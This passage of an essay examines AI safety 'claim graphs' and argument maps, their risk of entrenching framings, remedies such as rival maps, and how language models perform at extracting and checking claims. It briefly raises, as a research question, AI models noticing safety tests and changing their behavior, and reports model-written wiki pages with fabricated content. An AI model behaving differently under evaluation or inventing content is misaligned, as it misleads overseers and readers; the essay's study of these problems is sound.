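Few communities would wait about a hundred times as long to avoid a mistake that happens less than 1 percent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning few researchers, little data per round and little difference between the options.

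Some questions in AI safety fit that description. A handful of teams may study a question with a few models each, and the results may be hard to tell apart. Experiments with people also give some support to the idea that groups can share too much. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which people who always saw each other's solutions explored too little. The best arrangement let them see the others' solutions every third round, which left time for independent work but still let good ideas spread.

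However, every doctor in the model knows from the start that both drugs exist. The simulations therefore don't cover the most serious worry about claim graphs, which is that they could leave an option out.

### The early maps and the questions of 2026

Two maps of AI safety are old enough to compare with what came later. Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram left out several important premises because they seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community. One was orthogonality, the thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, explain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it to counter the assumption that a more intelligent system would naturally have better goals. Many people outside the field find that assumption reasonable. Someone who holds it would reject much of the case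 for AI risk but couldn't find the point of disagreement on the diagram.

Another omitted premise was the complexity of value, the idea that human values are too intricate to write down in a simple form. Since 2019, developers have trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and these models can discuss human values in detail. The diagram has no box for this evidence. It is relevant, though it doesn't refute the premise or show that AI will be safe, because a model that can describe human values may not act on them.

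The MTAIR project's 2021 map was broader. The table below compares the questions in the 2019 diagram and the modules of the 2021 map with six questions researchers were working on in 2026.

| Question in 2026 | 2019 diagram | 2021 map |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI speed up its own development? | Yes, as a question about recursive self-improvement | Yes, in the modules on how quickly AI would improve |
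| Can current methods reach human-level AI? | Yes | Yes, in the modules on routes to such systems |
| Do models notice safety tests and change their behavior? | Indirectly, in a remark about deception | Indirectly, through systems that learn goals of their own |
| Will reading a model's internals reveal what tests miss? | No | Only as part of safety research in general |
| Will people use AI for serious cyberattacks? | No | No module of its own |
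| What evidence should a developer need before release? | No | No module of its own |

Both maps covered the long-running theoretical questions well and questions about testing, misuse and governance poorly. A different selection of questions would change the tally, and some gaps were deliberate. Cottier and Shah were interested in AI systems that work against people, so they had no reason to include people who misuse AI. But a newcomer who learned the subject from their diagram could easily mistake its scope for the field's.

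The 2019 diagram accommodated one surprise, language models, better than a simpler map would have. The debate at the time often contrasted a single goal-directed agent with a collection of specialized services. Language models fit neither description well because, as Burden et al. describe, one general model can perform many tasks without separate training for each. The diagram had one box for goal-directedness and another for single versus modular systems, so a reader could describe a general system that wasn't a classic goal-pursuing agent by answering no in the first box and choosing the single system in the second. Splitting a debate into separate claims can make a map more flexible if the mapmaker splits it in a useful place.

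These gaps show that the maps were incomplete, but not that they limited anyone's research. Researchers produced a large literature on test awareness even though neither map had a box for it. This is only weak evidence against strong entrenchment, because there is little sign that many researchers used either map to choose their work.

Feedback on the maps might not have revealed the missing premises. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* was published in preliminary form partly to get criticism from the community, which it treated as a form of expert consultation. Such readers are good at spotting a faulty link between familiar ideas but less likely to notice an assumption they all share.

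Longterm Wiki has a similar problem. Ozzie Gooen wrote that it is meant to represent something like the median view of longtermists, people who give great weight to how the distant future goes. A median can hide a serious dispute. If three editors give a claim 70 percent and two give it 5 percent, the median is 70 percent, and the label doesn't show the minority view. The project's strategy memo raises the opposite concern, that the wiki could reify disagreements, making them seem more fixed and important than they are. Two researchers who differ over a badly worded claim might drop the dispute after a short conversation, but if the wiki lists it as a crux, other people may spend years taking sides.

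### Prose and informal consensus

Defenders of claim graphs can reply that framings also become entrenched without them. The papers Greenberg studied were ordinary journal articles, and AI safety has its own examples. According to Burden et al., researchers in the 2000s mostly modeled advanced AI as a rational agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it always takes the action with the best average outcome by its own measure. Burden et al. note that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously behave this way. The field began to scrutinize and diversify its original assumptions after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

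An even older example is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in the 1960s, the writer Vernor Vinge built on it in 1993, and it appears in the 2019 diagram as recursive self-improvement. It may have lasted because it was a good idea, but that is hard to tell from prose because nobody records which later arguments depended on it and which had independent support.

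Informal consensus can also change. Cottier and Shah noted in 2019 that support for a central assumption of the early arguments, that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, seemed to have fallen significantly within a few years. They credited two writers in particular, but couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the field. A graph with dated labels from named people would have shown which had happened.

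Defenders also argue that a graph helps critics find weakly supported claims. Greenberg exposed the weak support for the amyloid claim by graphing the citations behind it. He had to search 766 papers for relevant statements and classify the citations by hand, whereas a field that maintained such a graph would already have had the data. *Micropublications* proposes a format for this purpose, in which authors cite individual claims so that readers can trace each one to its data and methods.

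A smaller project tried this with claims about how many physicians die by suicide. According to a reviewer's summary in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*, the researchers traced the citations backward and could not identify a single primary source. Every chain ended in a paper that made the claim without citing anything, a paper that didn't seem to make the claim at all, or a source they couldn't get. A reader of any one of the citing papers would have seen a normal-looking reference.

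A graph could also help corrections spread. Zollman describes a model in which corrections spread less widely than the original error because only people who have already heard the false idea pass on its retraction. The automatic alerts described earlier would reach the editor of every claim that relied on the retracted study, even if that editor hadn't otherwise heard about the retraction.

These advantages apply only to claims in the graph. Greenberg's analysis worked because he searched for critical papers as well as popular ones. If editors enter only the studies they already know, they will reproduce the citation bias in a more official-looking form. A graph also won't help critics challenge a premise like orthogonality if its editors thought the premise too obvious to include. So claim graphs probably reduce entrenchment caused by repetition, but they could make entrenchment worse when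 a claim is missing or badly divided.

### Remedies

Hiding earlier ratings is the easiest protection against anchoring. An editor would enter a label and a reason before seeing anyone else's, as the repliCATS groups did when judging whether studies would replicate. Glenski and Weninger describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman of two online platforms. Opinions followed regular patterns where users couldn't see earlier ratings before voting, but where they could, opinions tended to be neutral or to form a polarized consensus that became more extreme. The platforms may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Editors should see each other's reasons after the first round, because those reasons contain useful information.

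Warning people about the bias probably isn't enough. Glenski and Weninger also cite a survey in which Reddit users thought social influence had little effect on their votes.

Dated labels are also easy to add. A reader who sees "0.9, March 2024, before any experiments" is less likely to treat the number as current, and an editor can see how much it has changed since. But the old number is still visible and can anchor readers. Neither dating labels nor hiding ratings changes the claim's original wording.

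Rival maps address problems with wording and missing claims. Two teams would map the same subject without seeing each other's work, then compare their lists of claims. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many successful methods of group problem solving work by keeping different solutions in play for a while before the group agrees. Separate maps would preserve different solutions without hiding experimental results from anyone.

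The overlap between the maps would also give a rough estimate of what both had missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one team lists 40 cruxes, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

(40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different cruxes, so about 10 are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently. Two teams from the same community would tend to list the same cruxes and omit the same premises, which would make the estimated total too low. At least one team should therefore include informed skeptics. The main drawback is the extra work, since projects in this field have struggled to maintain even one map. Editors could avoid most of that work by making rival lists only for the top-level questions.

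Scheduled rewriting would deal with outlines that nobody revises. Once a year, a few people who hadn't worked on the graph could list the field's main questions before looking at the existing list. The editors would then explain each difference or change the graph. In Stafford's example, people similarly worked alone for a while between looks at each other's solutions. Rewriting more often would make labels harder to compare over time. Each revision should record which old claims became which new ones.

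Between rewrites, editors could keep a public list of evidence that fits no existing claim. If a new claim would cover several items on the list, editors should add it without waiting for the annual review. They should also list the premises they left out as uncontroversial, as Cottier and Shah did, so that outsiders at least know where to object.

Rosenstock and colleagues recommend two other protections against settling too early, neither of which requires anyone to ignore good data. Communities can demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory, and they can keep some researchers investigating options that look less promising. A funder could do the second by reserving a small part of its budget for claims with low confidence labels, especially those whose labels rest on little evidence. This would sometimes fund research on bad ideas, but it would keep a mistaken label from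 preventing the study that could correct it.

A small experiment could measure how much a graph's starting point matters. Researchers would give several groups of editors the same claim and evidence, with the label starting at 30 percent for a random half of the groups and 70 percent for the rest. If the final labels averaged 45 and 55 percent respectively, a quarter of the original 40-point gap would remain. The researchers could test wording in the same way. Half the groups would start with claim B as a single claim and half with separate claims for different kinds of test, and all would then receive Zhuang and Aranguri's results. The main measure would be how many of the single-claim groups split the claim and how many only changed its percentage.

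## Can AI systems build and maintain claim graphs?

Language models can now cheaply do much of the extra work that rival maps and yearly rewrites would require. Ozzie Gooen, who generated Longterm Wiki entirely with language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, estimated that a basic page cost $3 to $6 and a nicer one $10 to $30. At the basic price, all 676 pages listed on the wiki's dashboard in March 2026 would cost about $2,000 to $4,100, or at most about 1 percent of the $400,000 a year the project assumed for two full-time staff.

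The same dashboard rated 159 of those pages, nearly a quarter, as at high risk of containing fabricated content. The rating doesn't prove that a page has any, but somebody has to read the page and its sources to find out. Models can therefore do the writing that skeptics say nobody will do, but they leave people with a great deal of checking.

### From documents to a graph

Building a claim graph with a language model takes about six steps. The running example about test awareness shows that each step can go wrong in a different way.

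| Step | What the model does | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Splits a document into single claims and records the passage behind each | Keeps "models detect evaluations and adjust their behavior" as one claim |
| Merge | Combines claims that mean the same thing | Treats "recognize a test" and "recognize a safety test" as equivalent |
| Link | Proposes support, dependence and tensions | Gives A and B separate support links to C, though C needs both |
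| Label | Assigns a probability or a grade | Turns an author's "may" into 0.5 |
| Check | Compares each claim with its cited source | Approves a claim that the source only partly supports |
| Update | Searches for new studies and revises the graph | Lowers the number on B when it should split B in two |

Early mistakes spread through the graph. If the model wrongly merges two claims, every link to either one points to the combined version, and the label has to cover both. Tensions are also hard to find because a graph of 10,000 claims contains about 50 million pairs, so software has to search for likely conflicts and show the model only those. A search for similar wording could easily miss the tension between C and the Sonnet 5 system card, which are worded quite differently.

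### AMTAIR's two stages

Meyer's system, AMTAIR, automates extraction, linking and labeling for one document at a time and produces a Bayesian network. A language model first lists the factors in the document's argument and which ones influence which. For example, from a passage about how advanced AI might end in disaster, it would extract a chain from the development of AGI to an intelligence explosion, then to power-seeking behavior, then to existential risk.

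In the second stage, the software generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the model looks for answers in the text. The model uses the author's number if there is one, and converts a phrase like "very likely" to something like 0.85. The best time for a person to correct the network's structure is between the two stages, because adding or removing a factor changes which probabilities the network needs.

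With an early version of Meyer's instructions, the model invented factors, apparently to fill perceived gaps in arguments, and confused causes with logical support. In later versions, Meyer told it to extract only causes. This makes sense for modeling how a catastrophe might happen, but a claim graph also has to include evidence. The Claude Sonnet 5 result is a reason to doubt claim C but doesn't cause anything C describes, so a model following Meyer's later instructions would probably leave it out.

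#### How the extractions compared with hand-built ones

Meyer asked two people experienced in argument analysis to build networks by hand from a paper on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. The two people agreed on roughly 85 percent of the main causal links. They agreed much less about probabilities. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 and differed by up to 30 percentage points.

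Meyer reports that AMTAIR's structures had F1 scores of about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items found, with a maximum of 1. Performance was about 20 percent worse on informal blog posts, where much of the debate about AI safety happens. In 70 percent of cases, AMTAIR's probabilities were within 0.15 of the experts' estimates. Errors of that size matter when a network combines probabilities. If five independent premises each have a probability of 0.8 but the system assigns each 0.65, the calculated chance that all five are true falls from 33 to 12 percent.

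These scores deserve little weight. They appear in an appendix that doesn't say how many arguments were tested, and the thesis's main text leaves comprehensive validation for future work and discusses what it "would likely reveal." The hand-built networks also look less independent than the comparison requires. The two that Meyer prints have the same factors in the same order and almost identical descriptions, including the odd phrase "seem unrelated with AI." One of the few differences is that one has "corporations" where the other has "cooperations." Whatever the explanation, two people working separately would be very unlikely to produce this pair, so it can't be used to measure how often human mapmakers agree.

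Even a careful comparison would have no single correct map to score against. Meyer gives a two-sentence passage that one expert might reasonably turn into a chain of three factors and another into a network of five. A system's score against one expert's map therefore partly measures whether it divides arguments the way that expert does.

#### Tracing a percentage

The larger danger is that the network's policy advice rests on a guess. Meyer illustrates AMTAIR's use in policy with a rule requiring developers to certify that a system is safe before deploying it. In the example, certification reduces the chance that a developer deploys a misaligned system from 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. This lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by roughly three quarters, from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

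The 5 percent is Carlsmith's original estimate. Meyer also attributes the 70 percent to Carlsmith's model, but it isn't one of the six probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises. Meyer bases the rule's effectiveness, 80 to 90 percent, on "similar regulations in other domains" but names none. The arithmetic is also questionable, because if certification prevented 80 to 90 percent of deployments, the chance of deployment would fall from 70 percent to between 7 and 14 percent, not to between 10 and 20.

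Meyer presents this as an illustration of the method. But a funder who saw only the result might move money from technical research to campaigning for certification because of an effectiveness figure that has no source. A graph could prevent this by showing, next to every calculated result, which inputs came from studies and which were guesses.

### An encyclopedia written by a model

The same problem affects Longterm Wiki, where an uncited percentage may be Claude's guess. According to the site's *About This Wiki*, pages can draw on separate data files that hold the cruxes, experts' positions on them, and probability estimates for important quantities. This makes the site easier to maintain, since an editor can correct a shared entry in one place.

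The site's links are less useful. Software can find pages that mention a subject without linking to it, but an ordinary link shows only that one page refers to another, not whether the first supports or conflicts with the second. Interactive diagrams show causes and effects for some subjects, but they also leave out most of the evidence.

Longterm Wiki runs more than 20 automatic checks for errors before an editor publishes a change. The checks it lists mostly concern form, such as whether a page's code works, whether dollar signs display properly and whether each link leads to an existing entry. A page with an invented statistic could pass all of these. An automated grading system also rates pages on six qualities, including rigor and novelty, and combines the ratings into a score out of 100. Contributors may not set this score by hand. This prevents people from inflating the scores of their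 own pages, but it also prevents an expert who finds a serious misreading from lowering a page's score.

#### Checking against sources

By May 2026 the wiki also had software that compared its data with the original sources. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* covers 10,239 records. The software confirmed 74 percent of them, found problems with 13 percent, and could not verify the other 13 percent, in 265 cases because of a dead link. The source contradicted the wiki in 141 cases. The site nevertheless reports an accuracy rate of 98 percent, because it counts only records that the software classed as confirmed, contradicted or outdated:

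7,562 ÷ (7,562 + 141 + 28) ≈ 0.98

This leaves out the 1,314 records that the software couldn't verify and about 1,200 with other problems. Some of the confirmed records are simple facts, such as an organization's annual expenses, which are much easier to check than a claim that a safety method works.

One example of the other problems is a claim in Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* that GPT-4 hallucinated, or made things up, about 3 percent of the time. According to the automated check, the cited source gives no such rate for GPT-4. It reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, and a separate estimate of 3 to 27 percent for chatbots in general. The 3 percent figure might still be right, but readers wouldn't find it in the cited source. The software rated the claim "partial," so the claim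 would not count against the 98 percent.

The check correctly found an unsupported number, but somebody still has to find a better source or remove the claim. The records with problems and those the software couldn't verify total 2,677. At ten minutes each (an invented figure), reviewing them would take one person about 446 hours, or 11 full working weeks.

Source checks also don't keep a page current. The latest results on the site are from May 18, 2026, when it listed no records as needing a recheck. QURI stopped developing software the next month, and *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* includes no commitment to keep the wiki running. A page on test awareness that passed every check in May would lack Zhuang and Aranguri's August result and Anthropic's September system card, even if each sentence still matched its footnote.

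In November 2025, Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate articles from scratch, which is how Longterm Wiki produces its pages. A claim graph could follow the same principle by letting models propose changes but requiring a person to approve them.

### Where to spend limited checking time

If a model produces thousands of claims, a person can't accept or reject each one, so editors need to know how many errors to expect and which ones to look for. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, tested both on 500 general documents. They had four language models, one of them with two prompts, extract facts for a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things, such as people and places, and whose links are the relations between them.

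Claude Sonnet 5 did best on accuracy, with 53 percent of its checkable facts correct, and GPT-4.1-mini did worst, with 27 percent. No model found more than 22 percent of the facts in the benchmark. Combining the 53 and 22 percent figures gives Sonnet 5 an F1 score of about 0.31, far below the scores Meyer reports for AMTAIR.

The task differs from mapping arguments about AI safety, so these figures don't predict how well models would build a claim graph. The models had to fit every fact into one of 96 predefined relations, which might be harder than copying out an author's main claims. The benchmark's annotators may have missed some true facts, which would make the models look worse than they were. Newer models may also do better. But a fact about where someone was born is usually clearer than a claim about when a safety test can be trusted.

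#### Why the obvious rule fails

Lin and colleagues then simulated an audit with time to review only a fifth of the extracted facts. A reviewer can check a whole fact or an entity, such as a person, that appears in many facts. Correcting an entity fixes it everywhere, so an obvious rule is to multiply each entity's chance of being wrong by the number of facts that use it and check the entities with the highest results first.

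The trouble is that a fact can have two errors. Suppose a reviewer can check one of two entities, each of which appears in a single fact:

- The first fact has a 60 percent chance of having both the wrong entity and the wrong relation. Otherwise it is correct.
- The second has a 40 percent chance of having only the wrong entity. Otherwise it is correct.

Under the rule, the reviewer checks the first entity because 0.6 is more than 0.4. But correcting that entity never repairs the fact, since the relation is still wrong. Checking the second entity repairs 0.4 facts on average. Checking the whole first fact would repair 0.6 on average, so it would be the better choice if it took the same effort. A sensible way to plan reviews is therefore to estimate how likely each one is to leave a fact completely correct.

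On two further sets of 500 documents, the obvious rule left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the original errors in the graph than a plan based on complete repairs. In one of the four comparisons, the rule left 5,137 errors and the plan left 4,845. Reviewing facts individually left 4,908, so the rule did worse than ignoring shared entities. In the development graphs, 28 to 29 percent of errors involved more than one faulty part, most often a wrong relation and an entity matched to the wrong entry.

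The remedy can be simple. Lin and colleagues also tried a plan that estimated the chance of each kind of error separately, then multiplied the chance that the entity was wrong by the chance that everything else was right. This plan left 4,827 errors in the same comparison, slightly fewer than the plan that modeled how errors occur together.

In a claim graph, a shared claim such as B corresponds to the entity. Suppose B has five links and a 30 percent chance of being badly worded. Under the obvious rule, rewriting B would repair 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 links on average. But if half of the links also have the wrong type whenever B is badly worded, the rewrite would repair only 0.75 links on average. Checking two or three of the links might then be a better use of an editor's time.

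These results assume that reviewers fix every error in what they look at, which real editors won't. A repair in the simulation could also mean deleting a wrong fact. Deletion is harmless if the fact was worthless, but an editor who deletes a badly worded version of B may remove the main point of disagreement from the graph.

### When two models agree

Having a second model check the first might save editors more time. In Lin and colleagues' study, a different model read each document and judged whether it supported the extracted fact. Adding these judgments improved the ranking of facts by their chance of being wrong, raising the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93 for GPT-4.1's facts and from 0.88 to 0.90 for those from Qwen, an open model.

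The benefit to the audit was smaller. When reviewers had time to check a tenth of the facts, the second model's judgments made no clear improvement, because the original ranking was already so good that nearly 99 percent of the facts sent to reviewers were wrong. When they had time to check three tenths, the judgments led to 1 to 3 percent more repairs. A second opinion is most useful when it changes which claims a person reviews, which often doesn't happen in a graph full of errors.

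The second model can also share the first one's mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may both misread a vague sentence or accept the same popular error. Suppose each of two models wrongly judges 20 percent of a set of yes-or-no claims. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4 percent of the time and both are right 64 percent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is:

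0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.64) ≈ 0.06

If the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes, both are wrong 10 percent of the time and both are right 70 percent, so the chance of error when they agree rises to 12.5 percent. If it repeats all of them, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with one model. An editor who sees two or three models agree can't tell these cases apart without checking a sample by hand.

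Lin and colleagues provide a little evidence that some errors are hard for more than one model to catch. Their checking models were worse at telling correct facts from incorrect ones in Qwen's set than in GPT-4.1's. A different model had checked each set, so the gap might have come from the checkers. When a third model, Kimi K2.5, checked both sets on 100 documents, the gap in AUROC was about as large (0.055, compared with 0.041 before). The sample is small, and the test doesn't measure how often two models make the same mistake, but it suggests that the difficulty came from Qwen's errors and that switching to another checker would not have removed it.

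Agreement means even less if a model is reading its own earlier work. Say Claude guesses that a safety method is 40 percent effective and puts the figure on a wiki page without a citation. A blogger repeats it, and when Claude later updates the page, it finds the blog post and cites it as a source. An automated check would then confirm that the source supports the claim. Greenberg found this pattern in citations about amyloid, but software could produce it in days, without anyone noticing that the figure didn't come from a study.

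Using a model from a different developer doesn't solve this problem, because it would read the same blog post. The graph needs to record the original source of each number, and the software should not raise a claim's confidence label unless the claim can be traced to a study, a dataset or a named person's judgment. Editors should also keep the model's guesses out of the material it searches during updates.

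### A workable division of labor

Models are best suited to work that a person can check quickly. They can search for new papers every day, propose claims alongside the exact passages that support them, flag possible duplicates and conflicts, and alert editors when a study behind a claim changes. An editor can compare a claim with a quoted passage in about a minute, but verifying a finished page requires finding its claims first.

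People should word the main questions, approve merges and decide the relations between claims that many others depend on. They should also set the confidence labels that affect decisions, since the machine scores in SCORE couldn't separate findings that replicated from those that didn't. A model could suggest a label and give reasons, but the editor should choose a number before seeing the suggestion, to avoid anchoring on it. Any label a person hasn't reviewed should be marked as a model's guess and left out of calculations.

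Editors should spend most of their checking time on the reviews most likely to leave an important claim and its links completely correct. They should spend the rest on claims chosen at random, including ones that every model approved, because only a random sample shows how many errors the whole process misses. If 20 of 100 sampled claims are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 13 and 29 percent, and readers should see that range on the front page.

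Before starting, the editors could measure how well a model extracts claims from their own field. Two people would each list the claims and links in the same 20 AI safety papers and posts, without seeing each other's lists or the model's. The editors would then compare the model's lists with each person's, and the two people's lists with each other, to see how much of the disagreement is ordinary human variation. Based on Meyer's timings, the two people would need 160 to 240 hours in total.

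The graph should grow only as fast as people can review it. If the editors can properly check 40 new claims a week, the model should propose the 40 that matter most to open decisions and keep the rest in a separate queue. A model could add thousands of claims overnight, but newer studies would make some of them out of date before the editors could check them.
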